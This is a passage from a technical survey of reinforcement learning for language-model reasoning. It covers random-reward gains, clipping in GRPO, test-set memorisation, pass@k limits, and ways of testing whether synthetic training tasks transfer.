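2. Each attempt gets a reward r, and the program turns this into an advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1.
3. The program makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

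If the rewards are coin flips, a correct attempt is as likely to have a negative advantage as a positive one. This is true even for a good model that gets most attempts right, because most of the attempts that get the lower reward are then also right. Averaged over all possible flips, the rewards push the model neither toward nor away from any attempt.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a theory of RL with unreliable rewards that makes the same prediction. If the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the model should learn at a rate proportional to 1 − a − b, which is zero when the checker decides by coin flip. In one experiment the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards, but it learned nothing when half were reversed.

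Although the average over all possible flips is zero, each training run follows only one sequence of flips, so the model drifts, possibly toward a better way of answering. Clipping, a feature of GRPO, can also turn random rewards into a consistent push.

Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move while the model trains on one batch of attempts. With the usual setting, once a token is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote the attempt, positive advantages stop pushing it up, but negative ones can still push it down. Once it is less than 0.8 times as likely, only positive advantages can move it. A token that started with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.6 and 0.4, so it tends to stay between them. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible for a probability. Only the lower limit applies, and its net effect is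 to raise the token's probability, so clipping favours what the model was already likely to write.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no robust improvement over 650 training steps. Further runs without clipping were very unstable, and some improved by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, disputes the explanation. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because the rest of the update averages out over many steps and the correction may not. Their training runs are better evidence. Performance often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so clipping can't be necessary for the gain.

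### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthen useful behaviors learned in pretraining. Their main example is code reasoning, in which the model writes code and predicts its output without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

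"Spurious Rewards" tested whether the Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of reasoning in Python caused their gain by making models without further training begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training that rewarded any answer containing the word "python" also helped only the Qwen2.5-Math models. The opening sentence gives a model no mathematical knowledge, so this is strong evidence that much of the gain was possible without learning any mathematics.

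Code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers containing code, the format-only reward no longer helped, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that training also strengthened other habits, such as avoiding repetition.

Correct rewards also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more code at first, but it later used less as its reasoning in words improved. The general model Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers and did worse when it used code. Most of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar difference on logic puzzles, where correct rewards reduced the use of code and random and format-only rewards had no significant effect. In *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), RL with correct rewards made the model's most successful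 ways of reasoning more common. Correct rewards can therefore favor more successful habits, while random rewards can at best strengthen the dominant one.

### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues argued in July 2025 that the random-reward gains came mainly from memorised test problems. Their first evidence was the partial-question test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The related model Qwen2.5-7B, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the original question about powers of 2 and then solved it.

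Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. This difference is very hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems.

The partial-question test shows that the model remembers the problems, but doesn't show that this memory caused the gain from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The model could not have seen these particular problems in pretraining. They trained it on 700 problems and tested it on another 300 with the same number of calculation steps, either five or ten. Rewards for correct answers raised the model's performance steadily, random rewards made training unstable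 without reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

This fits the memorisation account, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with a long string of sums, so random rewards could fail on the arithmetic even if no MATH-500 problem had leaked. Shao and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing on AIME 2025, a competition newer than their models. Uninformative and weak rewards changed the 7B model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so this result can't rule out a modest real gain, but it suggests that the large gains depended on older problems.

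Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B helped to trigger the recall of memorized answers. They studied problems that the model got wrong before training with uninformative rewards and right afterwards. When they restored the original weights in the main processing blocks of those layers, accuracy on these problems fell from 98% to 86% for MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% for Minerva, but stayed at 70% for a set from LiveMathBench.

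They also built a detector for signs of memorised answers and weakened 50 of the model's internal units whenever the detector found such signs. It found them on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right. With this intervention, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again and still answered the other 85% correctly. Some of those correct answers may rely on memories stored elsewhere, but the experiment directly links only about 15% of the new correct answers to these units.

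The choice of problems also weakens the case for memorisation. Yan and colleagues treated problems that went from wrong to right as memorised, although a better habit could produce the same change. In their later test, the untrained model already scored 78% on MATH-500, so it could already answer many of those problems. Minerva had one of the largest shifts after training, but Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only 0.37% of Minerva's problems when given partial questions. The model might remember Minerva's answers without remembering the exact wording of the questions, but that needs separate evidence.

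### Stronger starting models

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so rewards assigned by coin flip go to fewer wrong answers. They therefore predicted that random rewards could help a strong model from any family.

A Llama model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Training then became unstable and the score collapsed. With clipping, the model improved by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, although it may have seen the same test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder competition problems.

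These results show that the effect isn't specific to Qwen, but they don't rule out memorisation, because the Llama model's base and teacher models both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

The theory also explains less than it first appears to. For a group of G attempts, of which c are correct, Chen and colleagues calculate the average learning signal that random rewards destroy as

c(G − c)/G.

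When c of G attempts are correct, the average signal lost is c(G − c)/G. With 16 attempts, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so a strong model loses less. But a perfect reward would have supplied the same amount of signal, so random rewards destroy all of it on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

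### Reachability

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues, treats the response to random rewards as a measurement of the starting model. They call the result that further training can achieve its reachability. They define it as

Reach_B(θ) = sup over A in 𝒜 of E[J(A_B(θ))].

Here θ is the starting model, J is its score on the task and B is the training budget. A is a training procedure from an allowed set 𝒜, and A_B(θ) is the model it produces within the budget. E is the average over the random choices in training, and sup means the best value that any allowed procedure can reach or approach. The possible improvement is Reach_B(θ) − J(θ).

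To measure what a model can achieve without learning which answers are right, they allow only procedures that never use that information. Training with random rewards is one of these, so its average gain is a lower bound on the improvement possible without that information. They prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, meaning that changing which answers counted as correct would not affect training.

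They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo 2, a 7B model whose developers released copies from throughout pretraining and midtraining. They tested the checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% before RL. With the same training and correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Models with the same low starting score can therefore differ greatly in how prepared they are. A developer who compares two sets of synthetic tasks on two different models can't make the comparison fair just by matching the models' starting scores.

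Mao and colleagues found that neither correct nor random rewards helped early in pretraining. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. Shortly after midtraining began, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was intermittent over the rest of midtraining. Across the 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

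The large gains from random rewards on new problems are evidence that memorised test items can't explain every such gain. Results also vary widely between models and between runs, which may explain why Wu and colleagues found no reliable improvement on new arithmetic. But OLMo 2's midtraining data was chosen partly for particular tasks, so the model may have practised similar problems even if it had never seen the new ones.

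### The same answers, different learners

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many correct answers the model writes during training. Mao and colleagues tested it by training two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. In some runs the pretraining checkpoint wrote the answers for both, and in the others the midtraining checkpoint did. They trained each checkpoint 16 times with each writer.

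| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

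The midtraining checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from either set of answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain this difference. It may help explain why both gained more from the stronger checkpoint's answers.

The best final scores need more caution than the averages, because picking the best of 16 runs requires testing them all against the correct answers. Random rewards alone therefore can't produce the 80.0%. The average gain in that group was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have gained little or got worse.

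Next, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version of the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, while the other was entirely random. They took a later midtraining checkpoint that scored 20.5% on real problems and trained it 32 times on each version with random rewards.

The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while every recorded score without it was between 14.5% and 23%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The successful runs can't have learned mathematics from the rewards or from the questions, because there were no questions. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to write solutions in its usual way, and training then sometimes made this more reliable. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be as superficial as a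 better way of choosing the next word.

### What pass@k can show

Researchers often try to distinguish a new ability from an old one by giving the starting model many attempts. If it has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k averages this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has 100 problems and training has the following effect.

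| Problems | Chance of success per attempt before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easier ones | 50% | 90% |
| 30 harder ones | 10% | 30% |
| 30 hardest ones | 0% | 0% |

Training nearly doubles pass@1, from 23% to 45%, but pass@64 stays at 70%. Both before and after training, 64 attempts are almost always enough to solve the first 70 problems and never enough to solve the rest, so the model can't solve any problems that it couldn't solve before.

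Pass@64 can even fall. Suppose training raises the chance of success to 60% on 20 of the harder problems but lowers it to 0.5% on the other 10. Pass@1 is now 48%, but pass@64 is only about 63%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in models trained by RL on mathematics, some of which were rewarded only for correct answers. In one comparison, the RL model led by nearly 30% at first, but the starting model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that RL had made correct answers more likely but had reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

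The way GRPO works gives this conclusion some support. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, its rewards and advantages are all 0, so it learns nothing from that problem. It can learn to solve the problem only if what it learns elsewhere helps, or if the reward gives credit for partial progress.

But an unchanged pass@64 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing, partly because reliability can be a large part of an ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem in about 0.1% of single attempts, and has about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem in about 60% of single attempts. The starting model would also have succeeded with enough attempts, but most people would say that only the trained model can solve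 the problem.

Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to about 6% of the problems in 64 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for this and found that the starting model could also produce valid reasoning that led to correct answers. Such checks matter more as the number of attempts grows.

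An average can also hide new abilities. If training adds ten problems to those a model can solve and makes correct answers to ten others too rare to appear in 64 attempts, pass@64 stays the same. A report should therefore give the results for each problem. If RL has made a model's answers less varied, some solutions may have become rarer without disappearing. In the example where pass@64 fell to 63%, the model had a 0.5% chance per attempt of solving each of 10 problems, so it would still solve nearly all of them with 1,000 attempts at each.

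Finally, the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem before training doesn't determine what training can teach it. Mao and colleagues point out that sampling from a model a limited number of times can't reveal everything it could learn. Their end-of-pretraining checkpoint gained 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones, so much of the gain clearly came from information about correctness. They did not measure pass@k, so we don't know how many of the problems the checkpoint could already solve in 64 attempts.

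### Evidence that RL goes beyond the starting model

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is direct evidence that RL can take a model beyond what it could do in several attempts. The answers often had many decimal places, so exact answers were very rare. They therefore gave partial credit for being close. If the model's answer was a and the correct answer was b, the reward was

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1),

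where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Before training, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 16 attempts at each problem and kept its best reward. After training with correct rewards, the model exceeded that level. This is a demanding comparison, because it sets the trained model's ordinary performance against the best of 16 attempts by the starting model.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model could already do single calculations accurately and learned to stay accurate over a longer sequence. That would be a new ability in the ordinary sense, even though the model already had every part of it. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards but did not exceed its best-of-16 score, so the result depends on the starting model.

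Sixteen attempts is not many. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. The test problems also came from the same generator as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the new ability transfers.

Mao and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence from their checkpoints. They also describe work by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which a model learned when it was rewarded for intermediate progress, after rewards for the final answer alone had failed. This suggests that when a model fails to learn new problems, the reward may be the limit rather than RL in general.

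Other research measures how much of a model's answers RL changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. They had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL model's token. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model start with "Alright" alone recovered 35%.

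These results show that the base model could write nearly all of a successful solution, but not that it could solve the problems without help. A student who needs a hint on one line in 25 may know most of the method but still can't finish the problem alone. Similarly, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed what a model was likely to write without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. A model might become much better at using an internal representation that stays the same.

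### What a developer can claim

A developer whose model improves after training on synthetic tasks should normally claim only that training made it more reliable. To claim that the tasks taught a new ability, the developer needs a stricter test:

1. Use problems newer than the starting model, from outside the training generator.
2. Give the starting model its best prompt and a large number of attempts, such as 256 per problem. Set aside the problems it never solves.
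3. Give the starting model a fresh set of attempts at those problems. Some will have escaped by bad luck, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt still has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row.
4. Test the trained model on the same problems. It should solve a substantial share of them in one attempt or a few, and its reasoning should be valid.
5. Repeat the training with random or format-only rewards, using several seeds, and repeat the whole experiment with a model from another family.

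If the trained model solves problems that the starting model never solved, the tasks probably taught it something it could not readily do before. If it improves only on problems that the starting model sometimes solved, eliciting an existing ability could explain the whole gain, although the tasks may also have taught the model to combine old skills more reliably.

Elicitation can still be very valuable. Most users ask for a single answer and can't tell which of 64 answers is correct, so a rise in pass@1 from 23% to 45% matters to them even if pass@64 stays at 70%.

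Elicited abilities can also transfer. If puzzles make a model check for missing cases, and it already knew how to do this in algebra, its algebra may improve even though the puzzles taught it no algebra. But the benefit depends on what the model already knew. The sentence about Python that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Before buying synthetic tasks that improved someone else's model, a developer should therefore test them on their own model and check whether a better prompt would give the same gain for much less money.

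## Choosing tests that tell the explanations apart

A control run can show that synthetic tasks caused a gain, and repeated attempts can show whether the starting model already solved the problems sometimes. Neither shows how widely the improvement applies. To find out, a developer needs tests on which the rival explanations predict different scores, and should write down the predictions before seeing any results.

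### Distance from the training tasks

Tests can be close to the training tasks or far from them. The table takes a model trained on logic puzzles as its example.

| Test | Example | What a gain makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Unseen puzzles from the same program | Memorised training puzzles | A shortcut that works on all of the program's puzzles |
| Harder items | Puzzles deeper than any in training | A routine that works only at the trained depth | The same shortcut, if it survives at greater depth |
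| New task types | Grid puzzles written by other people | Dependence on the program's wording and layout | Similar puzzles in earlier training data |
| New domains | Geometry or medical questions | Tricks that work only on puzzles | Elicitation, answer format or longer reasoning |

For an agent, an unfamiliar interface is a similar step away from training.

Comparing gains at several distances from the training tasks is often more useful than relying on the most distant test. If a model trained on logic puzzles gains 2 points on new kinds of logic puzzle and 10 on medical questions, it has probably learned something other than logic. A distant test can also miss a real but narrow skill, so a model that gains nothing on medical questions may still have learned some logic. Distant tests also need more problems, because the skill helps with only some of them and the expected gain is smaller.

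*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that tests of generative AI should exclude any item that is too similar to a training item. Traditional machine learning draws training and test items from the same source, so many test items closely resemble training items. To apply this rule, a developer has to decide what counts as similar. A measure based on wording or topic would miss semantic duplicates, which are problems that look different but can be solved by the same method.

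### Benchmarks that share a format

Developers often support a claim of transfer with a long list of benchmarks on which the model improved. Suppose the gain on benchmark i is s_i + f + e_i, where s_i comes from the skill, f comes from an answer format that all the benchmarks share, and e_i is random error. The average over n benchmarks is then

(average of s_i) + f + (average of e_i).

Adding benchmarks reduces the random error but leaves f unchanged. Suppose the skill adds nothing, f is 5 points and each benchmark has a standard error of 3 points. One benchmark will show a gain of about 5 ± 3 points, and the average of nine will show about 5 ± 1. The extra benchmarks only make the developer more confident in a gain that comes entirely from format.

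The same is true of anything else the benchmarks share, such as a harness or a tendency to favour long answers. Most of the eight benchmarks in the ScaleLogic study are mathematical, so improvement on all of them is weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations would be.

Gains on four benchmarks that require a number, an option letter, a working program and a short essay would be better evidence of a transferable skill than gains on eight that all require a boxed number. A developer can also test the same questions in two formats. Both versions need nearly the same skill, so a large difference between the gains suggests that some of the improvement comes from the format.

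### The pattern of gains

If training taught a specific skill, the model should improve where that skill is needed and stay about the same elsewhere. The developer can sort tests into these two groups in advance and calculate

D = (average gain where the skill is needed) − (average gain elsewhere).

Anything that helps equally in both groups, such as better formatting, cancels out. But the model must be able to show gains in both groups. A model that already scores 98% can't show much of a gain, and neither can one that is close to guessing, as Olmo 3 was on the control benchmark for murder mysteries.

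*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a good example from image generation. Their program places coloured circles, squares and triangles in a scene, lists what is true of the scene, and turns some of those facts into a prompt. A typical prompt is for three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Because the original scene meets every requirement in the prompt, the requirements can't contradict each other. Another program then checks the model's picture by finding the patches of each colour, classifying their shapes, and comparing their number and arrangement with the prompt.

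Researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by RL on easy prompts with at most one relation each. Its accuracy on 10,000 shape prompts rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. On three groups of prompts harder than any in training, accuracy rose by 17.2, 8.3 and 1.4 percentage points.

The test of transfer was GenEval, whose prompts name real objects. Training on shapes raised the model's score from 0.616 to 0.729, while a model trained by RL on GenEval2, a related set of prompts about real objects, scored 0.688. The shape-trained model beat the GenEval2 model by 0.150 on position, 0.103 on counting and 0.025 on giving each object the right colour. The two did about equally well on single objects, pairs of objects and simple colours. These must be differences between the two trained models, because the three leads add up to about 0.28, and gains over the untrained model would have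 to add up to about 0.68 across the six categories.

Comparing two trained models is useful because general effects of RL on image quality should appear in both. A third model, trained by RL to draw legible text, is another control. Its text accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.962, but its GenEval score rose by only 0.009. Successful RL on an image task was therefore not enough by itself to produce the GenEval gain.

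The shape-trained model's text accuracy rose by 0.111, although none of its training prompts asked for text. We wouldn't expect this if the model had only learned to count and arrange objects. It may have learned to follow prompts more exactly in general, or to draw cleaner edges. When Li and colleagues trained on harder shape prompts instead, the gain on GenEval2 grew from 0.031 to 0.123, while the gain in text accuracy shrank to 0.060. This suggests that the two gains have different causes, but the comparison uses only one training run of each kind, and the GenEval2 test has only 80 prompts.

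GenEval uses an object detector to score pictures, so a model might learn to score higher without drawing better pictures. Li and colleagues therefore showed three annotators pairs of pictures from the original and shape-trained models without saying which was which. On 160 prompts from outside the shape program, the shape-trained model won 71.6% of comparisons (95% interval: 65.9% to 77.1%), with ties counted as half a win. When two annotators both chose a picture, they agreed 83.8% of the time.

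This is good evidence that the pictures improved, but weaker evidence of why. The annotators chose the picture they preferred, not the one with the right number of objects. They favoured the shape-trained model in 69.6% of comparisons on text prompts and 62.9% on GenEval prompts, which is not the pattern expected from a skill at counting and positioning objects. The training also slightly lowered the model's scores for visual appeal, and the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading.

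Several results would have counted against the skill explanation. Equal advantages on single objects and on positions would have suggested that the pictures were just better overall. If training on text had raised GenEval as much as training on shapes, RL itself would have been the likely cause. If people had seen no improvement, the detector would have been the most likely source of the gain. Among the actual results, the gain in text accuracy comes closest to contrary evidence, and it is a reason to describe the skill more broadly than counting and positioning. But if the description is so broad that it implies gains everywhere, the pattern of gains can't test it.

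### Problems with changed content

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, question whether unseen problems from a benchmark still test generalisation. They trained one model by RL on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems. If P_train and P_test are the two models' accuracies on the test problems, their performance gap is

(P_test − P_train) / P_test.

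A large gap means that having seen the test is a real advantage. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler contains competition math problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on 10% of training problems | RL on all training problems | RL on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
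| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gap was below 1% on all four benchmarks. With SFT on worked solutions, it was 34.6% on MATH. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from pattern matching in models trained by RL.

The small gap may be due more to RL than to the benchmarks. A right-or-wrong score gives a model much less to memorise than a worked solution does. On every benchmark except GSM8K, a tenth of the training problems also produced most of the gain. We would expect this from elicitation, since the model would need only some practice, and it would hardly matter which problems it practised on. In either case, if even RL on the test problems raises scores no more than a little ordinary practice does, a similar gain from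 synthetic tasks is weak evidence that they taught the model anything that ordinary practice wouldn't.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues then trained five copies of the 7B model, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level. All five had an average accuracy across the levels of between 78.6% and 80.1%, but the copy trained on the hardest problems scored 64.0% on those problems, while the others scored 52.0% to 57.0%. They argue that averages hide such differences and that benchmark results should be broken down by level. That is sensible, but each copy was tested on its own level with problems it had trained on, so the 64.0% may include memorised answers.

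On a separate test with 40 problems per level, training the 7B model on the hardest level raised its accuracy on that level from 50.0% to 52.5%, a gain of one problem. The 3B model improved more, from 22.5% to 47.5% after training on the hardest level and to 32.5% after training on the easiest. These gains are probably a little too high because the researchers used the same test to choose the checkpoints.

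Their next test varied how far the test problems were from the training data. They used an embedding model to map 44,785 problems by meaning and trained on 2,000 that lay close together. They sorted the rest into five groups by distance from the training problems and tested on 80 from each group.

| Gain over the untrained model | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
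| 7B model | 7.25 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 1.25 | −2.50 |

The losses in the furthest group amount to two or three problems, so they could easily be chance. The steady decline is better evidence, because if distance made no difference, one model's five gains would fall in this exact order only once in 120 times. But both models took the same test, so the second model's decline isn't fully independent confirmation. The distant problems may also have been harder or of a different type. Training another copy on 2,000 problems chosen at random from the whole collection would help show whether the narrow training caused the decline.

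### When a problem changes the rules

In the last test, a language model rewrote MATH problems so that each included a false rule and had to be answered using it. The RL-trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one problem, the rule for counting the divisors of 12 added two numbers that the usual formula multiplies. The answer under that rule was 5, but the model gave the usual answer, 6.

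Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models recite memorised rules instead of reasoning. These scores can't show that RL made the models worse at this without the untrained models' scores on the same rewritten problems. Flawed problems may also explain some of the failures. In a sample of 50 problems, reviewers judged about 5% unsolvable and about 7% ambiguous.

A model can fail such a problem even if it can apply the rule. Another rewritten problem defined average speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The official answer was 1/60 km/h, but the units should be hours per kilometre. A person might reasonably assume that the question contained a mistake and answer 60. Models also learn to correct users' mistakes, which conflicts with an instruction to use a false rule.

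A developer can separate the two causes by giving the same rule a made-up name. If the problem defines the "blick" of a journey as its time divided by its distance, the definition doesn't conflict with anything the model remembers about speed. A model that calculates blicks correctly but fails when the same rule redefines speed can follow an unfamiliar rule, but has trouble when the rule conflicts with what it remembers. If it fails at both, it probably lacks the skill. The developer can also tell the model that the false rule is intentional, and count how many of its wrong answers match those the usual rule would give.

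A failure that comes only from conflict can still matter, because accountants and lawyers often use familiar words in unusual senses, and a model that falls back on the ordinary meaning will make mistakes in their work.

### Giving both models the same practice

Two models can score differently on a benchmark because one has had more practice with that type of task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares this to a weaker student who crammed for an exam and a better one who didn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed giving every model the same relevant training before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that this removed apparent gaps between newer and older models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model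 Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) used the same method to make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

The original method used SFT, which needs suitable training data. Many benchmarks have none, and the choice of data can change the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs only one problem with a known answer:

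1. Train the model by RL on that problem, so that it learns what kind of response the test expects.
2. Have the model answer each test question 32 times, without giving it the correct answers. Treat its most common answer as correct, reward the responses that agree with it, and repeat this for several hundred steps.
3. Test the model in the usual way.

The one labelled problem can be essential. On a benchmark of medical diagnoses, a small model that skipped the first step, training on that problem, learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses because the reward required only that answers agree.

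Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had trained further. In the published results, the further-trained models led by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models had the same practice, the lead almost disappeared. A Llama model's disadvantage on MATH-500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned to imitate a much stronger model's reasoning, kept a consistent lead.

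Some of the shrinkage probably comes from differences in measurement. Most of the scores before practice were copied from the original papers, which used their own prompts and harnesses. The better Llama model scored 50.0% in its own paper but 46.27% after the extra practice, so the two set-ups differed.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their method also makes the model more reliable by rewarding its most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, this reward can push its accuracy on that question close to 100%. Greater reliability is one of the main things that RL on synthetic tasks is supposed to produce. When a gap disappears after such practice, the untrained model could have closed it without many correct answers to learn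 from. This is evidence of elicitation, but it doesn't show that the original gain was only a matter of format.

The model practises on the test questions, so it might overfit to them. To check this, Wang and Heckel had the model practise on half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. This kind of practice doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs rarely look alike, so a majority vote means little.

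A developer can use this method to compare a model before and after training on synthetic tasks. Both versions should get the same labelled problem, questions and number of steps. If the trained version still does better, familiarity with the benchmark is unlikely to explain the difference.

### From mathematics to other domains

RL on mathematics is the most common test case for transfer between domains. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models with their starting models. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four on other kinds of reasoning, and four on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained by RL transferred better than those trained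 by SFT, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

These models differed in many ways besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once by SFT on a larger model's solutions and once by RL with rewards for correct answers. The table gives average scores.

| Benchmarks | Before training | SFT | RL |
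|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6% | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% as the RL model's average on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.

ACPBench, a set of questions about planning, makes transfer look larger than it probably was. The starting model scored 10.7% on it, and the trained models scored 65% to 69%. Such a large jump from every kind of training suggests that the starting model often failed to give a readable answer. On the other reasoning tests, the RL model still gained an average of 9.5 points, including 15.1 on hard science questions and 10.9 on programming, while the SFT model gained an average of about 1 point.

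Format may also explain part of the damage from SFT. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, the SFT model scored 2.3%. The usual version of this test asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model must often have given no answer that the grader could use.

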